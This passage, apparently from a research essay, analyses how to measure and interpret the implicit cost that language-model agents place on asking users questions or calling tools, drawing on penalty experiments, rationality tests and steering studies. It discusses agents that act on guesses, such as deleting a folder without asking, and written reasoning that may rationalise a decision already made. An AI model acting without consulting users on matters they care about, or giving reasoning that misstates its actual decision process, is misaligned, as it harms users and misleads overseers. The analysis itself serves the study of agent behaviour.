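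By these standards, a cost on asking is unwanted when it makes an agent guess about something that the user cares about and could easily settle. When the log-folder agent deletes a folder without asking, it comes close to OpenAI's example of what should not happen. A fixed cost does the most harm on tasks with stakes like those in training, and less as the stakes rise. A discount is more dangerous because the agent becomes more reluctant to ask as the potential damage from a wrong guess grows.

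### An experiment that varies only the penalty

An experimenter could test whether training puts a cost on asking by training copies of one model on the same tasks with penalties of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 per question, where a right answer earns 1. The prompts would never mention the penalty. The experimenter would then give every copy the test with stakes and prices, and fit its implicit cost k and the value v it places on a reply. If agents simply absorb the penalty, k should rise by as much as the penalty does, and v should stay the same.

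The same design can test the other two origins.

| What the experimenter varies in training | Implicit cost k | Value placed on a reply, v |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per question | Rises with the penalty | No change |
| How often simulated users give a useful reply | No change | Rises with the share of useful replies |
| Whether the model ever tries a question, or raters see what it led to | No reliable estimate if asking is a habit | No reliable estimate if asking is a habit |

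In the last case, the experimenter should see the rate of asking change by a similar amount at every price and level of stakes.

The copies should also be tested on new tasks, such as unclear emails, and with new ways of gathering evidence, such as web searches. A cost that appears only on the training tasks is closer to a learned routine than to a general reluctance. If it carries over to emails but not to searches, the agent has a cost of interrupting people rather than a cost of information.

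Existing experiments suggest three precautions. The training method should not divide rewards by their standard deviation, because penalties of 0.02 and 0.20 may then have almost the same effect. Each penalty needs several training runs, because copies trained with the same penalty can differ by chance. Every copy should first pass the test with a dominated option.

Published work has covered parts of this design. Xu and colleagues varied a penalty between otherwise identical runs, but tested the resulting agents at only one level of stakes and with no cost for searching. Berant and colleagues showed that a response to cost can carry over to new cost values, but the model could read the cost. Neither experiment estimated k and v separately.

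The copies trained without a penalty would be as informative as the others, because if they also tend to avoid asking, removing the penalty from training won't be enough to fix the problem. The tendency may come from an earlier stage, perhaps from the human writing that models learn from first, in which people seldom ask what the reader meant.

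## Whether an inferred cost describes the agent or only its behaviour

Suppose an engineer tests the log-folder agent and finds an implicit cost of 0.25 per question. People can accept that number and still disagree about what it describes. On the *as if* view, which Caplin, Martin and Marx take of their pseudo-costs, the number summarizes a pattern of choices and is good if it predicts further choices. On a stricter view, it should be a property of the agent that stays the same when the wording or the task changes. Perhaps it should also correspond to something inside the model that makes the agent ask fewer questions.

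The disagreement is partly about purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts an "inference culture", which tries to recover the objectives behind people's choices, with a "control culture", which tries to find a policy that works. An engineer choosing an agent may need only a good prediction of its behaviour, while a researcher who wants to know what training did to the agent also needs to know whether the inferred cost describes the agent itself.

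### Preferences and mistakes

One argument holds that behaviour alone can never satisfy the stricter view. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores actions, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner fits, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it receives.

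Suppose the log-folder agent asks whenever the reply is worth more than the stated price plus 0.25. At least five pairs produce exactly this behavior.

| What the agent values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Points, minus 0.25 for each question | Takes the best action |
| Points only | Overstates every price by 0.25, then takes the action that looks best |
| The exact opposite of the first row | Takes the worst action |
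| Nothing | Follows the rule regardless |
| Doing whatever the rule prescribes | Takes the best action |

More tasks won't help, since the five pairs agree on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function yields the policy, so the program for any pair that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The last two rows add almost nothing to the policy's program, so they are always among the simplest. The third row adds only two minus signs to the first, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that dislikes asking from one that loves asking and always does the opposite of what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about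 the reward or the planner, which no observation of behavior can supply.

The argument is valid, but it is a weaker objection here than in its original setting, where a machine has to work out what a human wants. In the folder experiment, the engineer sets the points and can tell the agent how likely its folder is to be right. If the agent's choices follow the points over a wide range of stakes, the mild assumption that the agent is trying, more or less competently, to earn points is enough to rule out the last three rows.

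Even this doesn't distinguish the first two rows, because the agent that dislikes asking and the agent that miscalculates the price have the same highest accepted price at every level of stakes. To tell them apart, the engineer needs another assumption about how mistakes differ from preferences. A plausible one is that mistakes shrink when the agent can reason for longer or sees the correct calculation, while preferences don't. Under this assumption, if the inferred cost falls from 0.25 to nearly zero once the prompt gives both expected scores, the engineer can call it a mistake. The small models tested by You et al. chose much better between two actions when they were given the expected scores, so at least some of their apparent trade-offs came from bad arithmetic. But this assumption can fail too, for example if the model takes the calculation as a hint about what the user wants.

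Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. A real engineer has seen only part of it, so new observations can test a fitted rule. A rule fitted at stakes of 5, 10 and 20 may be wrong at 40. If it is right, the success supports all five rows equally, because they contain the same rule. Correct predictions are therefore evidence for the rule, but they don't favour interpreting its 0.25 as a cost.

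### What a passed test leaves open

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing and training language models with *representation theorems*. Under these theorems, behavior satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective explains it. The paper's three theorems concern probabilities, shopping budgets and investment portfolios, but Caplin and Dean's theorem has the same form.

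NIAS and NIAC are together necessary and sufficient for that kind of rationality, so if the folder records satisfy both, no further analysis of the same records can show that the agent isn't weighing costs. A critic would have to collect new records with different stakes or wording, or look inside the model. Passing doesn't identify a single objective, however, since many usually fit a finite set of choices. Andrews also points out that coherence isn't enough for good behavior. An agent that put a cost of 5 on every question could pass and still be useless.

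A pass also means little if the test was easy. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency in dividing a budget, but the tasks involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Harder tests can lead to different conclusions. Other researchers had inferred from forced choices between statements that large models have stable values. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) systematically varied those choices and concluded that the earlier claims may have been overstated. Models were less incoherent when they had time to reason.

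Andrews's simplest test, which comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, is a useful check before inferring a cost. Suppose exactly one of two folders is right, and the agent gives folder A an 80% chance and, when asked separately, gives folder B 40%. Someone who bets half a unit against each folder at these odds wins 0.1 whichever is right. If A is right, the bettor loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on A and wins 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on B. If B is right, the bettor wins 0.4 on A and loses 0.3 on B.

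The inconsistency also leaves the agent's cost undefined. The agent gave 80% to A and 40% to B, so its chance of error if it picks A could be either 20% or 40%. At stakes of 1, a decisive reply is then worth either 0.2 or 0.4. If the agent refuses to ask at a price of 0.3, the first value requires no implicit cost and the second requires at least 0.1. An engineer who had asked the agent about only one folder would have reported one of these results without noticing the other.

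### Which agent has the cost

Tests of consistency assume that all the answers come from one decision-maker, but with a language model it's not obvious who that is. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and testing consistency within it, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. Within a role, contradictory answers to paraphrases of the same problem count as violations. However, Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "economist" made a model's budget choices substantially less consistent.

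An agent should also put a different cost on asking a question when the prompt says the user is a surgeon in the middle of an operation than when it says the user is a trainee with a free afternoon. Changing "delete" to "remove" in the instruction shouldn't affect that cost. The cost therefore belongs primarily to a model together with its role, its tools and the software around it.

The trade-off inferred from a model's answers can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to abstain from a multiple-choice question whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and kept the most effective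 one. Thirteen of the 20 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. Any trade-off fitted to the answers Gemma gave with the chosen prompt therefore describes the model in combination with a prompt selected because it worked.

An engineer can still test whether a model has a cost of its own by measuring that cost under many wordings. If one model's cost ranges from 0.22 to 0.28 over 20 wordings and another's from 0.05 to 0.09, the difference comes from the models. If both range from 0 to 0.5, the measured costs mostly reflect the wordings.

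Costs may also fail to carry over between tasks. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but slightly underused the search tool, and Cheng and colleagues found the reverse pattern in Qwen3-4B, so a single number for "reluctance to use tools" would not describe either model. Qwen3-4B skipped necessary calculator calls on 14.5% of problems and made unnecessary ones on 12.0%, but it searched unnecessarily on 23.1% and skipped a necessary search on 18.7%.

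### Signals inside the model

Developers can read and alter a model's internal states, which gives them evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't have. In *steering*, researchers find a direction in those states that correlates with some behavior, then shift the states along that direction while the model runs. If a model has an internal cost of asking, researchers should be able to make the model ask more by turning down the signal for that cost.

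Kumaran and colleagues come closest to looking for such a cost, because they separate confidence from the rule that turns confidence into action. When they gave GPT-4o the option to abstain without stating a threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. This implies that every abstention, needed or not, is 0.23 times as bad as an error. But the trade-off didn't come from the model alone, because the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

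They then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction for confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the decision rule, which would mean that steering mostly altered the model's belief and not its trade-off. However, they measured the change in confidence by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of the "abstain" option, and the model chooses whichever option is most probable. This measure is nearly the same as the decision it is supposed to explain, so it was bound to account for much of the effect.

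Kumaran and colleagues suggested that "implicit cost asymmetries" were the likely reason models departed from the thresholds they were given. For instance, when GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only 46%. But the 80% is the researchers' estimate, derived from the model's output probabilities. A model whose own estimate was 46% would behave the same way without any special dislike of errors. The study also gives a reason to doubt that one number captures the model's belief. The confidence that models stated in words predicted abstention even after the researchers accounted for the output probabilities, although it was a worse predictor of whether the answer was right.

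Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, also steered the decision to use a tool. They compared a model's internal states on requests where it was likely to call a tool and requests where it was unlikely to. Shifting Qwen3-4B's internal states along the resulting direction raised its tool-call rate from 7% to 82%, and shifting them the opposite way stopped the calls. The direction also affected calls to six tools that weren't used to find it, including email and a weather service, and the same procedure worked in four other models.

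The extra calls were also sensible. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions about obscure facts rose from 29% to 56% with about one search per question, and the new searches were concentrated on facts the model was unlikely to know. A lower cost per search would be expected to have these effects. But when Chen and colleagues set the signal to the same value for every request, raising that value increased Gemma-4-E4B's tool use from 1% of the time to 100%, and Qwen3-4B's only from 1% to 16%, so Qwen3-4B's decision clearly depends on more than this signal.

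Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, found a signal that looks more like a belief. Between one and three neurons, depending on the model, distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones in two data sets. The researchers altered three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B while it read ambiguous questions from one of the sets, all of which it had previously answered directly. The model then asked for clarification or declined to answer for 52% of the questions. Mistral 7B, with its single neuron altered, did so for only 18%. The clear questions were often the ambiguous ones with a missing date or place filled in, so the neurons may partly detect such details rather than ambiguity itself.

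A model may have the relevant belief without using it. Cheng and colleagues found that the signal for needing a tool and the signal for calling one pointed in nearly unrelated directions at the place where the model chooses its next word. The mismatch between need and action persisted even where the signal for need was strong. This is evidence against the model simply comparing need with cost at that point, although it could make the comparison earlier. In the two Qwen models, the two directions were more similar in the middle layers on arithmetic problems.

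An agent's written reasoning may be unreliable evidence of a cost, even when it mentions one. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports experiments that detect a decision to call a tool before any visible reasoning begins, then suppress or inject that signal to see how the reasoning changes. If the decision comes first, a paragraph about not wanting to bother the user may justify the decision without having caused it.

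None of these studies measured how steering changes the highest price a model will pay for information. Based on the line from the stakes-and-price test, if steering lowers an implicit cost by 0.1, the highest accepted price should rise by 0.1 at every level of stakes. If steering instead raises the value that the agent puts on a reply, say from 0.20 to 0.25 per unit of stakes, the highest accepted price should rise by 0.5 at stakes of 10 and by 1 at stakes of 20.

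Even the first result wouldn't prove that the model contains a cost. In the logistic model of asking, anything that makes the words of a question more likely by a constant amount also looks like a lower cost. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering finds a "control handle" on a behavior, and that more evidence is needed to claim the model represents the concept. The signal should work in new settings, affect little else, and combine properly with the rest of the model's computation. For a cost of asking, the engineer could also check whether, without steering, the signal is stronger under the wordings that produce higher fitted costs.

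### When to take a cost seriously

How much evidence an engineer needs depends on what the engineer wants to say about the cost.

| Result | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| The cost predicts choices at stakes and prices not used to fit it | Using the cost as a summary of this agent in this role |
| The cost stays about the same when the prompt changes but the payoffs don't | Expecting the summary to hold for ordinary users, who word things differently |
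| The cost carries over to other tasks, with points of the same size | Attributing the cost to the model |
| An internal signal rises and falls with the cost, and changing the signal changes the cost equally at all stakes | Saying that the cost has a counterpart inside the model |

The first result is necessary because a number that fails to predict is useless on either view. If an agent meets only the first two standards, its inferred cost can still be useful, as long as the engineer doesn't apply it to a different job. The internal evidence can't replace the rest, because a signal that reliably turns questions on and off could control a habit as easily as it could represent a cost.

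### When a summary is enough

Defenders of the as-if view can reply that most practical decisions need only the first two rows. A company choosing between two agents for the same job can fit a cost to each under the prompt it intends to use. If one agent behaves as if each question cost an extra 0.25 and the other as if it cost an extra 0.05, the company can predict which will guess too often without knowing how either works internally.

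Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't undermine this use. They worry about a machine that infers a person's reward function and then acts on it. If the inference is wrong, they can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. A developer who corrects an agent already knows what the user values and only has to predict how the agent will respond to a change, not give the agent what it values.

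An inferred cost that only summarizes behaviour can also be enough to correct that behaviour. A reward of 0.25 per question cancels the extra cost whether the agent dislikes asking or overstates the price, because it follows the same stopping rule in both cases.

The two agents may behave differently when something else changes. Suppose the real price of a question is 0.05 and the developer has added the reward of 0.25. An upgrade then gives the agent more time to reason. If the agent disliked asking, it still does, and the reward remains correct. If it was overstating the price, the extra reasoning may remove the error. In that case, the agent gains 0.20 from every question even when the reply is worthless, so it asks about everything. A developer who relies on the summary has to measure the cost again after each upgrade. Knowing that the cost came from an arithmetic error would have let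 the developer remove the reward in advance.
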